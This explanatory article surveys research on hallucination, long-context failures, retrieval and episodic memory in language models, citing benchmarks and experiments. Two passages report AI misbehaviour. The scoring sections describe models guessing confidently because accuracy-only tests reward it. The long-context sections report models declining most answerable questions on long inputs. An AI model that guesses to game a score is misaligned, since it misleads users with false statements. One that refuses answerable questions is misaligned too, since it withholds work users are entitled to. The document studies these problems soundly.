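# Retrieval and Episodic Memory as Remedies for Long-Context Errors and Hallucination in Language Models

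## Hallucination, context and external memory explained

A large language model is a computer program that learns to continue text by training on a vast body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. The models sometimes hallucinate, which means they state as fact something that is false or that no available source supports. They also make mistakes when their input is long, even if it contains the right answer. Two widely used remedies are retrieval, which fetches outside documents as evidence, and episodic memory, which keeps a searchable record of earlier events, findings or conversation. Both usually leave the trained model as it is and change the information it can use while it writes.

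### How a model writes

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A selection rule picks one, the new token joins the text, and the computation runs again. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, write the principle as a product:

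$$p(w_1 w_2 \ldots w_n) = \prod_i p(w_i \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1})$$

A language model computes the probability of a text as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. No step in generating text this way checks whether it is true. If the text so far reads "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on" and his birth date never appeared in the training data, some date is still the most likely continuation. If the model writes a wrong date, it then predicts every later token from text that includes the error.

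Attention is how earlier text influences the next token. At each position, the model compares a learned description of what would be relevant there with a learned description of every earlier token. It turns the matches into weights that add up to one, then blends the information from the earlier tokens in those proportions. In "the trophy did not fit in the case because it was too big", a large weight on "trophy" lets the model treat "it" as the trophy. Models run many of these comparisons in parallel, across many layers.

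The context window is the text, measured in tokens, that a model can take into account at one time. Instructions, the user's question, any supplied documents, the conversation so far and the model's unfinished answer all share this space. Parametric memory is what the model retains from training in its weights (the numbers that training adjusted). The weights store facts blended together, with no record of where each came from, and stay fixed until someone trains the model again. Text in the window is verbatim, and anyone can check or replace it, but it has no effect once it leaves the window.

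### Three faults that look alike

Suppose a user asks a model to summarize a leaflet that says, "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899. It consists of wrought iron." The year is a misprint for 1889. The model writes, "The Eiffel Tower, a wrought-iron structure, opened in 1899. Gustave Eiffel's company built it. Visitors still admire its steel frame."

The date is wrong, though the leaflet supports it. The remark about Eiffel's company is true, but nothing in the leaflet supports it. The claim about a steel frame contradicts the summary's opening words. It is also false and absent from the leaflet, so one claim can have several faults. A reader without a source could catch only the contradiction.

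Researchers disagree about which of these count as hallucinations. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) discuss an earlier survey that counted all three, calling them fact-conflicting, input-conflicting and context-conflicting. They reject that grouping and define a hallucination as output inconsistent with the training data (extrinsic) or with the input (intrinsic). They treat truth about the world separately, as factuality. By their definition, the 1899 date is not a hallucination, because the model followed its input, but the true remark about Eiffel's company is one. They also give the example of a model whose training data ended in September 2023. If it names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics after the 2024 Paris games, its answer is out of date but not a hallucination.

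Their practical argument for the split is that abstention, meaning declining to answer for lack of evidence or knowledge, prevents hallucinations but adds no knowledge, whereas retrieval can add it. But outsiders rarely know what a commercial model was trained on, and *HalluLens* itself has to assume that the training data included Wikipedia. Knowing that the model copied a false date faithfully also doesn't help a user who acts on that date. The wider definition of hallucination, which covers false or unsupported statements, suits that user better. It also leaves a separate word, grounding, for the agreement between a statement and the evidence it is supposed to rest on. The 1899 date is well grounded but wrong, and retrieval can produce the same result when it fetches a bad document.

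### Why models guess

Part of the explanation lies in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a preprint of the 2026 article, compare writing with a simpler task: sorting statements into valid and invalid. Any model can serve as such a sorter if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above some threshold. A model that wrote only valid statements, with probabilities that matched its training text, would then have to sort well too. So where sorting is impossible, errors in writing must follow:

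$$\text{error rate} \geq 2 \times \text{sorting error} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and $\delta$ measures how far the model's probabilities deviate from the training text. Both corrections are small for something like a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates for every right one and follows no pattern. A related result gives the rule of thumb that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors. Capitals of countries appear many times in the training data, and models rarely get them wrong.

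Later training could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that tests discourage this. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that a blind guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, a model that guesses on 3,650 such questions can expect to score ten points and make 3,640 false statements. A model that abstains makes no false statements but scores no points, so it ranks lower.

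A penalty for errors changes the sum. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points and the model is right with probability $p$, the expected score for answering is $p - L(1-p)$. That beats the zero for abstaining only when $p$ exceeds $L/(1+L)$. For a model that is 60% sure:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | Expected score at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 |
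| 9 | 90% | −3.00 |

Most influential tests sit in the top row. Of ten that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The results they published in 2026 for SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show how this affects rankings. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly, 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if each error loses one point, it scores −56.2 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini scores −4.8.

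The same article reports an experiment on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they differed. Accuracy fell for all four, in GPT-5's case from 49% to 42%, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have rejected this useful safeguard. But with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, all four scores rose, GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.28.

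Arithmetic shows that guessing is the best strategy under such scoring. The claim that test scores keep models guessing is an inference about how companies choose and train them, and the experiment supports it only indirectly. Another of its results suggests that incentives are not the only cause, and that a model told the penalty for an error can still misjudge how likely it is to make one. When the question announced a penalty of three or nine points, all four models, answering without the double check, still scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

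Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess either. As Kalai and colleagues note, when a search doesn't yield a confident answer, a test with no penalty for wrong answers still rewards guessing.

### Retrieval and episodic memory

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches an outside collection, such as Wikipedia, a company's files or the open web, and gives the model the passages it finds before or while the model writes. The passages enter the context window, where the model can attend to them as it does to the user's question. This gives the model access to facts that are too recent, rare or private to be stored in its weights, and lets readers check the answer against the passages. However, the search may miss the right passage, and the model may not follow it even when the search finds it.

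Episodic memory stores particular events with their time, place or order so that they can be recalled later. An event might be a user telling an assistant in March that she had moved to Lisbon, or a test that failed an hour ago during an agent's long task. Software typically keeps records of these events outside the context window and brings a few back when they seem relevant. This often resembles retrieval, but the records come from the system's own history, and more depends on their timing. "She lives in Porto" and "she lives in Lisbon" may both be accurate records, and only their dates show which one to use.

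The term "episodic memory" comes from the psychologist Endel Tulving, who in 1972 distinguished memory for events a person lived through at a certain time and place, such as arriving in Lisbon, from semantic memory, which is general knowledge, such as the fact that Lisbon is the capital of Portugal. Parametric memory roughly resembles semantic memory because it holds general knowledge without a record of the occasions on which it was learned. A dated log roughly resembles episodic memory.

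The analogy with human episodic memory is limited. Tulving later made a sense of reliving the past central to episodic memory, and there is no reason to think a database has one. People rebuild a memory each time they recall it, while a log returns the original words exactly, unless a model summarised them before they were stored. Repeated episodes also feed into people's general knowledge, but a language model's weights do not change when a new entry is added to its log. Many products sold as "memory" also store facts about a user without a date or occasion, which Tulving would have classed as semantic memory.

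### Scoring long text claim by claim

A long answer can't sensibly be marked simply right or wrong, because even a single sentence often mixes supported and unsupported information. In biographies that ChatGPT wrote in 2023, 40% of sentences did. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) therefore splits each answer into atomic claims, which are single checkable statements, and compares each claim with a chosen source. The score measures the answer's precision, which is the share of its claims that the source supports. It assumes that support is never debatable, that all claims matter equally and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come reasonably close to meeting these assumptions.

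Human annotators applied the method to biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and the search-based Perplexity AI 71.5%. Those systems are now outdated, but the method is still used. Human checking cost about four dollars per answer, so Min and colleagues also automated it. A program fetched passages for each claim, and a language model judged the claim. For each system, the best automatic version came within two percentage points of the human score, but the best version differed between systems. Automatic judgments of single claims were less reliable than the average scores, in which errors in opposite directions cancel out.

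In 2024 Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which checks claims through Google searches and so can evaluate text on topics other than biographies. The choice of source still matters. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with a Wikipedia search and compared the resulting claim counts with SAFE's. The correlation was 0.93 for supported claims but only 0.82 for unsupported ones.

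The following example shows what precision misses: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911. She discovered radium in 1908 and died in 1944." This passage makes five claims. The claims about Warsaw and the two prizes are correct, but Curie discovered radium in 1898 and died in 1934, so precision is 3/5.

Recall is the share of expected facts that the answer includes. Suppose the reference list for Marie Curie has six facts: her birthplace, her two Nobel Prizes, the discoveries of polonium and radium with their dates, and the year of her death. The paragraph covers three of them, so its recall is 50%. F1 combines precision and recall by taking their harmonic mean.

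| Version of the paragraph | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five claims | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| Two false claims removed | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| Birthplace only | 100% | 17% | 29% |

Removing the two errors improved the paragraph, but removing the Nobel prizes as well made it nearly useless without changing its precision. Min and colleagues acknowledge that precision doesn't measure omissions, and give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but omits how she returned to the line of succession. FActScore also excludes refusals from its average. Saying less can raise a model's precision, whereas leaving questions unanswered lowers its score on tests of accuracy.

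Measuring recall is harder, because someone has to decide which facts belong on the list. SAFE avoids this by dividing the number of supported claims by a target number. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, call this brittle because the target was the median number of claims that a group of models produced, which is a poor guide to what a given question needs. A bare count also counts three trivial truths about Curie as much as her birthplace and two Nobel prizes. *LongRecall* (2025) instead computes the share of facts in a reference set that the answer covers, as in the Curie example.

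Jafari and colleagues build their reference set by extracting facts from retrieved documents, and they can weight each fact by its relevance to the question and its importance to the topic. With all facts weighted equally, GPT-4o-mini reached 33.4% precision and only 7.2% recall on prompts from a collection called LongForm. On prompts for the 183 biographies, its precision was 13.3%, compared with the 58.3% that human checkers gave the older ChatGPT. The newer model is unlikely to be that much less accurate. The automatic judge was given only the documents retrieved for each prompt, so it probably marked many true claims as unsupported when the evidence was in other documents.

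## Why long inputs cause errors

A model may use a document poorly even when it fits in the context window. The first widely discussed evidence of this came from *Lost in the Middle* (2023), which compared how often models found a piece of information at different places in a long input. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, describes the result as a U-shaped curve across six model families. Models did best when the information was near the beginning or end of the input and worst when it was in the middle.

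Newer models vary in how much a fact's position affects their accuracy. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) inserted invented facts into Balzac's *La Comédie humaine* and asked four models from 2025 about them. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 found almost every fact, wherever it was in the input. Claude Haiku 4.5 still showed the U shape, and its accuracy on questions that required an inference fell to nearly 50% in the middle of the input. GPT-5-mini's accuracy dropped to about 80% at the halfway mark.

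Ebrahimzadeh and Salili also scattered ten facts through an input of the maximum length, in nine patterns. GPT-5-mini reproduced all ten when the facts clustered near the two ends and none when they clustered in the middle. They treat this as near-certain proof of a structural weakness (p ≈ 0.00001), but they count ten answers about one input as ten independent trials, when a single bad run could have produced all ten failures.

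### Context rot

Position is only part of the problem, because accuracy also generally declines as inputs grow. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), which tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, helped spread the name "context rot" for this decline. Chroma started from the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides one sentence (the needle) in a long text and asks the model to find it. Models score almost perfectly on the standard version, in which the question shares words with the needle. Chroma kept the question and needle the same and changed only the length of the surrounding text, so a harder question could not explain any decline.

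Accuracy fell with length in every experiment, and it fell faster when the question resembled the needle less. In one version, the question was about the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate, and the answer in the needle was to write every week. Chroma then added near misses, such as advice from a college professor to write every day. One near miss lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, with larger effects in longer inputs. Claude models tended to fail by responding that they could not find an answer, while GPT models most often gave a confident wrong one. Moving the needle among eleven positions did not notably change accuracy.

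Chroma builds retrieval software, so it has a commercial interest in showing that a large context window is not enough, but it published its code so that others could repeat the tests. The models it tested are now well over a year old, and long-context scores have risen a great deal since.

### What current scores measure

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the model's results on an eight-needle test called MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution). According to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), the test inserts several requests in the same format, with their replies, into a large body of other text, and the model has to reproduce the reply to a particular request. For example, a conversation might contain eight requests for a poem about rain, and the model might have to reproduce the sixth poem.

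Anthropic uses GraphWalks, a test that fills the context window with a network of nodes joined by arrows. The nodes have meaningless names made of digits and letters. One task is to list a node's parents, which are the nodes with arrows pointing to it. The other is a breadth-first search, which follows the arrows from one node and lists the nodes exactly a given number of steps away. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives scores for Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Claude Fable 5 but fewer safeguards.

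| Test | Model | Shorter inputs | Longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-needle MRCR (256K–512K; 512K–1M tokens) | GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 96.3% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GraphWalks parents, F1 (256K; 1M) | Claude Mythos 5 | 99.96 | 97.5 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 90.1 | 58.5 |
| GraphWalks breadth-first search, F1 (256K; 1M) | Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 73.7 | 45.4 |

Willison (2026) commented in *GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI may have overcome one of the lasting difficulties of long contexts, which is a fair reading for finding and copying text. The eight-needle test is harder than it may sound, because the model must distinguish the right request from seven nearly identical ones. But the answer is always in the input, the question specifies which one to return, and the model only has to copy it. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can combine facts from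 different parts of a contract, choose between two documents that contradict each other, or notice that the contract doesn't answer the question.

GraphWalks requires more work with the text. Finding a node's parents takes a thorough scan for one name, while in a breadth-first search each lookup depends on the last. Mythos 5's score fell by only 2.5 points on the parents task between 256K and 1M tokens, but by almost 12 on the search. Chroma points out that a longer input here also means a larger graph and so a harder puzzle, so length may not be the only cause. The task also involves no ordinary language. Outsiders cannot repeat the 1M runs through Anthropic's public interface because the problems exceed its one-million-token limit.

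### How evidence loses attention

One explanation for these errors is competition for attention. Because attention weights add up to one, the evidence loses whatever share other text gains. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, writes the evidence's share as:

$$a^* = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + \sum_{j \neq *} e^{s_j}}$$

Here $s^*$ is the attention score of the evidence, which measures how well the evidence matches the model's query vector, and each $s_j$ is the score of another token. Because the formula raises $e$ to the power of each score, a small difference in score makes a large difference in weight.

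Suppose the evidence is one token with a score of 5, and each neutral token, which is unrelated to the question, has a score of −5. The evidence has a weight of $e^5 \approx 148.4$, and a thousand neutral tokens have a combined weight of $1000 \times e^{-5} \approx 6.7$, so the evidence gets $148.4 / 155.1$, or about 0.96, of the attention. If the input also contains five rival statements that each give a different answer to the question, each treated as one token with a score of 4.5, then each adds a weight of about 90. The total weight rises to about 605, and the evidence's share of the attention falls to about 0.25.

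| Other text in the window | Share left for the evidence |
|---|---|
| 1,000 neutral tokens | 0.96 |
| 1,000 neutral tokens and one rival | 0.61 |
| 1,000 neutral tokens and five rivals | 0.25 |
| 1,000,000 neutral tokens, no rivals | 0.02 |

With these scores, one rival receives as much attention as about 13,000 neutral tokens. The last row shows that enough irrelevant text also leaves the evidence with little attention. As the input grows, the evidence keeps its share only if its score rises further above the rest. Whether length matters in practice therefore depends on how low a trained model scores irrelevant text, which only experiments can determine. The example also covers only one of a model's many attention calculations.

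### Does length do harm by itself?

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (October 2025), Du, Tian and colleagues argued that longer inputs make language models perform worse even when the models retrieve all the relevant information. They took short problems that models usually solve, put the necessary information at the start and the question at the end, and inserted filler between them. The problems involved adding three numbers from a list of fifty variables, school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and short programming tasks (HumanEval).

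To check whether the model had failed to find the evidence, one study asked it in a separate run to recite the evidence and the question word for word. When inputs were padded to 30,000 tokens with essays by Paul Graham, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems without any deviation. Its accuracy in solving the problems still fell by 24.2%.

Essays might distract a model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. Accuracy still fell on all four tasks, by at least 7% at 30,000 spaces for both Llama and the similarly small Mistral 7B. It also fell when they moved the evidence right next to the question and put the spaces before both. In one example, a model given 25,000 spaces correctly worked out that x2 equals 100, then wrote that it could not solve the problem because it did not have the value of x2.

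The last version of the experiment masked the filler, which hid it from the attention calculation but left the positions numbered as if it were still there. The model then processed only the words of the short problem, with a large gap in their position numbers. At 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy fell from 97% to 47% on the variable sums and from 57.3% to 7.3% on programming. The smallest drop for either model was 7.9 points.

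Larger commercial models other than Claude held up better in the test with blanks. At 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o still added the variables perfectly and lost one point on MMLU and seven on GSM8K, while Gemini 2.0 gained six points on GSM8K. Claude fell from 82.2% to 14.6% on MMLU. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so refusals or unreadable answers seem a likelier cause than weaker reasoning. The figures published for Claude on variable sums and on programming are also identical at every length, which looks like a copying error. Du and colleagues did not run the recitation check on the commercial models because those models sometimes refused to recite.

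One proposed remedy is to have the model copy out the relevant evidence from the long input, then answer from a new, short prompt containing only that evidence and the question. On GSM8K problems with 26,250 tokens of essay filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. Part of the gain came from something other than removing the filler, because accuracy also rose by 5.6 points on problems that had none. GPT-4o gained between zero and four points on two sets of questions about supplied documents. If the model fails to copy out evidence it needs, the second prompt won't contain it, and the answer can be worse than if the model had answered from the whole input.

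### Neutral filler and rival statements

Liu reached a different conclusion in November 2026. The test hides a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long input and asks for the river's code. Liu surrounded the statement with either neutral filler (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or more statements in the same form, each giving a code for one of 51 nouns. The total length and the statement's position stayed the same, so only the content of the filler differed.

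With neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 96% to 100% of questions correctly on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. With the competing statements, its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% on inputs of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Most of the drop came from rival statements, which gave the river a different code. On inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models Liu tested scored at least 97% with no rivals and between 25% and 52% with at least one. Statements about the codes of other nouns made very little difference.

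These figures overstate how badly the models read. As Liu describes the task, nothing marks one of the river's codes as the right one, and a competing input of 32,000 tokens contained about 50 rival codes on average, so even a perfect reader could only guess. But ambiguity explains only part of the loss. Dividing belief equally between two codes would halve the probability of the right one, whereas in inputs of 2,048 tokens, a single rival typically cut the probability that Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the right code to about a quarter.

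Liu also measured attention directly by tracking the eight heads (parallel attention calculations within a model) that gave the evidence the most weight in a short input. On average, the share of their attention on the evidence fell from 0.51–0.77 in short inputs to 0.17–0.31 among competing statements. Across 126,473 trials, this share accounted for 35% to 58% of the variation in how much probability the right answer lost, depending on the model, while input length accounted for 2% to 8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed close to zero until the share dropped to about 0.35, then rose steeply.

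This evidence is correlational. Liu did not alter the attention to see whether the answers changed, and rivals could draw attention away and cause wrong answers through separate mechanisms. In inputs without rivals, where models made few errors, the attention share accounted for only 2% to 10% of the variation. The models are also small by current standards, with at most three billion parameters, and the attention results come from a single artificial task. GPT-6 Astra's eight-needle score suggests that a much larger model can distinguish near-identical passages when the question specifies which one is needed.

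The result still matters for retrieval, because a search for passages that resemble the question will tend to return competing statements too. Removing duplicates and resolving contradictions before the text reaches the model may therefore help more than shortening it. A retrieved passage can also conflict with what the model learned in training (its parametric memory), which is a separate problem.

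### Lookup and reasoning

Liu's strongest objection to Du and colleagues is that masking itself lowers scores. In the river test with 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored between 96% and 99% when the neutral filler was visible and between 48% and 54% when a mask hid the same filler. If length were the cause, scores should have fallen equally in both versions. Liu argues that masking leaves a jump in the position numbers that never occurs in training, and that this unfamiliar input caused the drop.

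Blank space has a similar problem. On MMLU, Liu compared several kinds of filler at 4,096 tokens, again with Qwen2.5-1.5B:

| Filler on MMLU, 4,096 tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text, visible | 57.5% |
| Neutral text, masked | 53.9% |
| Blank space | 36.0% |

Thousands of consecutive spaces did far more harm than the same amount of neutral text, so they poorly represent the effect of ordinary length.

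These objections weaken two of the experiments by Du and colleagues, but not the one with essays. The essays were visible, ordinary prose that had nothing to do with the problems, and accuracy still fell. The tasks also differ, since finding the river's code takes one lookup, whereas a mathematics problem requires the model to find several facts and carry intermediate results from step to step. A model that can recite the evidence when asked may still fail to use it properly at each of those steps.

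In lookup tasks, irrelevant text reduces accuracy only a little, but competing statements reduce it a lot, at least in small models. In reasoning tasks, a long input probably does some harm even without competing statements. The best support for this comes from two older models of seven and eight billion parameters, and Liu did not test visible neutral text on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens. Neither experiment included long, ordinary filler in a reasoning task with a current frontier model.

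### Inventing answers that the documents don't contain

The questions in the tests so far can be answered from the input. Users also ask about things that aren't in their documents, and a model should then decline to answer. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, March 2026) measured how often models fabricate an answer instead. The experiment used 172 billion tokens and covered 35 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

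Roig filled a database with invented people, organisations and facts, then used templates to turn the entries into documents. Because the documents came from the database, a program could mark every answer without a human or another model judging it. Some questions were about an entity that appeared in none of the documents, and others were about a detail that a particular document left out. For example, if no document mentions a company called Harlow Foods, any address a model gives for it is fabricated.

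The lowest fabrication rate was 1.19% at 32,000 tokens, 3.19% at 128,000 and 10.25% at 200,000. This looks like a ninefold rise, but GLM 4.5 achieved the first two figures and Qwen3 Next 80B the third. Only 11 of the 35 models could take 200,000 tokens, and GLM 4.5 was not among them. Comparing the same models at each length gives a fairer picture:

| Fabrication rate | 32K tokens | 128K tokens | 200K tokens |
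|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 44.4% | 52.2% | 52.1% |
| Median of the 11 models tested at all lengths | 23.3% | 22.1% | 41.0% |

As a group, the 11 models did not fabricate more as inputs grew to 128,000 tokens, but they fabricated much more beyond that length. Every model fabricated more at 200,000 tokens than at 32,000, by anywhere from under one point to more than 60. These figures are best cases because Roig chose, for each model and length, the temperature (a setting for how randomly the model picks its next token) that gave the fewest fabrications.

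A model's ability to find facts did not predict how often it invented them. At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B both answered about nine in ten questions correctly when the answer was in a single document. When questions had no answer, GLM 4.5 Air fabricated one 3.4% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 49.5%. Size didn't explain the gap either, since the much larger Llama 3.1 405B still fabricated answers 26.5% of the time. Roig suspects that some developers train their models specifically to resist fabrication. This fits the results, but the experiment did not compare training methods.

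Scores also fell more for combining facts than for finding them. As the input grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B's score fell from about 93% to 82% on questions about a single document, but from 93% to 61% on questions that required counting, adding or comparing across several documents. As in GraphWalks, the longer version was also a harder task, because it had more documents to combine.

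Eliav found a different pattern in July 2026 with models including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The test used an invented world of 8,780 named entities in inputs of up to 512,000 tokens. The models fabricated nothing in 5,760 answers to questions about details missing from the text. The use of newer models probably explains part of the difference, but two Qwen open-weight models also fabricated nothing, so differences in the questions or instructions may matter too.

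The models in Eliav's test declined to answer more often as inputs grew. When a question stated a false value for something in the text, Claude Sonnet 5 declined to answer 15% of the time at 2,000 tokens and 79% of the time at 512,000, even though the text contained the true value. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate rose from 0% at 2,000 tokens to 90% at 128,000. A model that declines nearly every question can have a fabrication rate of zero, so that rate means little unless the model still answers the questions it can.

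### The cost of telling a model not to guess

Developers often add an instruction such as "if the answer is not in the text, say that you do not know". Ebrahimzadeh and Salili ran every test on the Balzac text with and without such an instruction. It changed little in three of the four models. In GPT-5-mini, at its full length of 272,000 tokens, the instruction raised the share of questions with no fabrication from 73% to 90%. But the model found only 72% of stated facts, down from 89%, and its accuracy on questions that required an inference fell from 88% to 68%. The declines were smaller in shorter inputs. Averaged over all lengths, the model found 90.3% of stated facts with the instruction and 96.4% without it.

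At full length, GPT-5-mini gained 17 points in avoiding fabrication and lost 17 in finding stated facts. If a user asked equal numbers of questions with and without answers in the text, the instruction would cause about one missed fact for each fabrication it prevented. That is worthwhile for someone checking a contract, where an invented clause could do more damage than an unanswered question, but not when nearly all the questions have answers in the text.

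## How errors build up in long outputs

Long outputs can accumulate errors even when the input is short. Suppose a report makes 100 claims, each with an independent 99% chance of being right. The chance that all 100 are right is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. At 99.5% accuracy per claim, it is about 61%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the calculation around. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of a flawless result falls to $s$ after this many steps:

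$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per claim | Chance that 100 claims are all right | Claims before that chance falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | about 14 |
| 99% | 37% | about 69 |
| 99.5% | 61% | about 138 |
| 99.9% | 90% | about 693 |

Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of text that has a 50% chance of containing no errors. When 1% of claims are wrong, precision averages 99% whether a text makes ten claims or a thousand, so it doesn't measure how length affects the chance of an error-free text.

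### Why errors are not independent

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, that no step affects another and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues adopt these assumptions only for illustration, and none of them holds for real text. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get the birthplace, employer and prizes all wrong. Each prediction also depends on what the model has already written. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) therefore separates two sources of error at each step, inaccuracy in the model's prediction and errors already present in the text it is continuing.

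Dependence between errors can make a flawless text more likely. If 100 errors fall at random among 100 texts of 100 claims each, about 37 texts have none. If the errors always come in groups of five, all in the same text, at least 80 texts have none, but every faulty text has at least five errors.

### Snowballing and self-conditioning

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press et al., 2023) gave an early account of how one error leads to another. ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then made false claims to justify it. When asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. Many of the false claims therefore came from keeping consistent with the first answer rather than from missing knowledge.

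Sinha and colleagues tested a more general effect in 2025. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn the user named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old error did not count twice.

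Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. For Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, the chance of having made no errors dropped below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

Either the length of the conversation or the errors in it could explain the fall. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. When every earlier answer was right, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still almost perfect on that turn. As the share of wrong answers rose, their accuracy fell, and larger models were no less affected than smaller ones. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. A likely reason is that training teaches a model to continue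 a text plausibly, so a record full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely.

Reasoning before answering removed the effect in this task. Qwen3 models trained to reason first were equally accurate on turn 100 whether all or none of the earlier answers were wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer to those answers. Deleting earlier turns helped models that did not reason, while telling them to check their answers helped only partly. Reasoning also let models do more in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 failed to add more than six numbers at once without reasoning, while GPT-5 could add 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432 with at least 80% accuracy when they reasoned first.

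Reasoning may protect long writing less well than it protects a running sum, because a model can add up a list again without consulting its old totals, but the sixth chapter of a report has to build on the first five. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) inserted wrong answers into the conversation as if the model had given them earlier, then asked the same question again. Accuracy on 43 spatial problems dropped by an average of 37% across Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's accuracy fell even though it could reason for up to 2,048 tokens. In this test the model could copy an earlier answer to the same question, whereas the earlier totals in the running sum were answers to different questions.

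Models sometimes recover from errors. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tested this by planting an error partway through a correct chain of reasoning and having the model continue from it. About 27% of continuations corrected the error, 45% reached the right answer without mentioning it, and 28% carried it through to a wrong answer. A simpler, rule-based classification of the same continuations put the last figure at 43%, so the estimate depends heavily on the method.

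### Do false claims spread through factual prose?

The evidence on ordinary factual writing is mixed. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people. The share of supported claims fell from 94.5% in 100-word biographies to 90.5% in 500-word ones.

To test whether early errors caused the decline, Zhao and colleagues falsified the opening sentence and let the model continue. One biography, for example, gave Harrison Ford's birth date as 14 July 1943 instead of 13 July 1942. The remaining sentences were 91.2% accurate after a false opening and 90.8% after the original. The amount of preceding text also made no difference. A 200-word section on a person's career was about 92% accurate whether the section before it was short or long. Accuracy did fall when the model had to write more about one subject. Biographies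 with 400 words on a single topic were two to three percentage points less accurate than those with 200 words on each of two. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model runs out of facts it can produce reliably and fills the remaining space with less certain ones.

The test of early errors was mild because about 83% of the claims in the falsified openings were still accurate, and little else in a biography depends on the exact day of birth. A false profession or nationality would be a stronger test.

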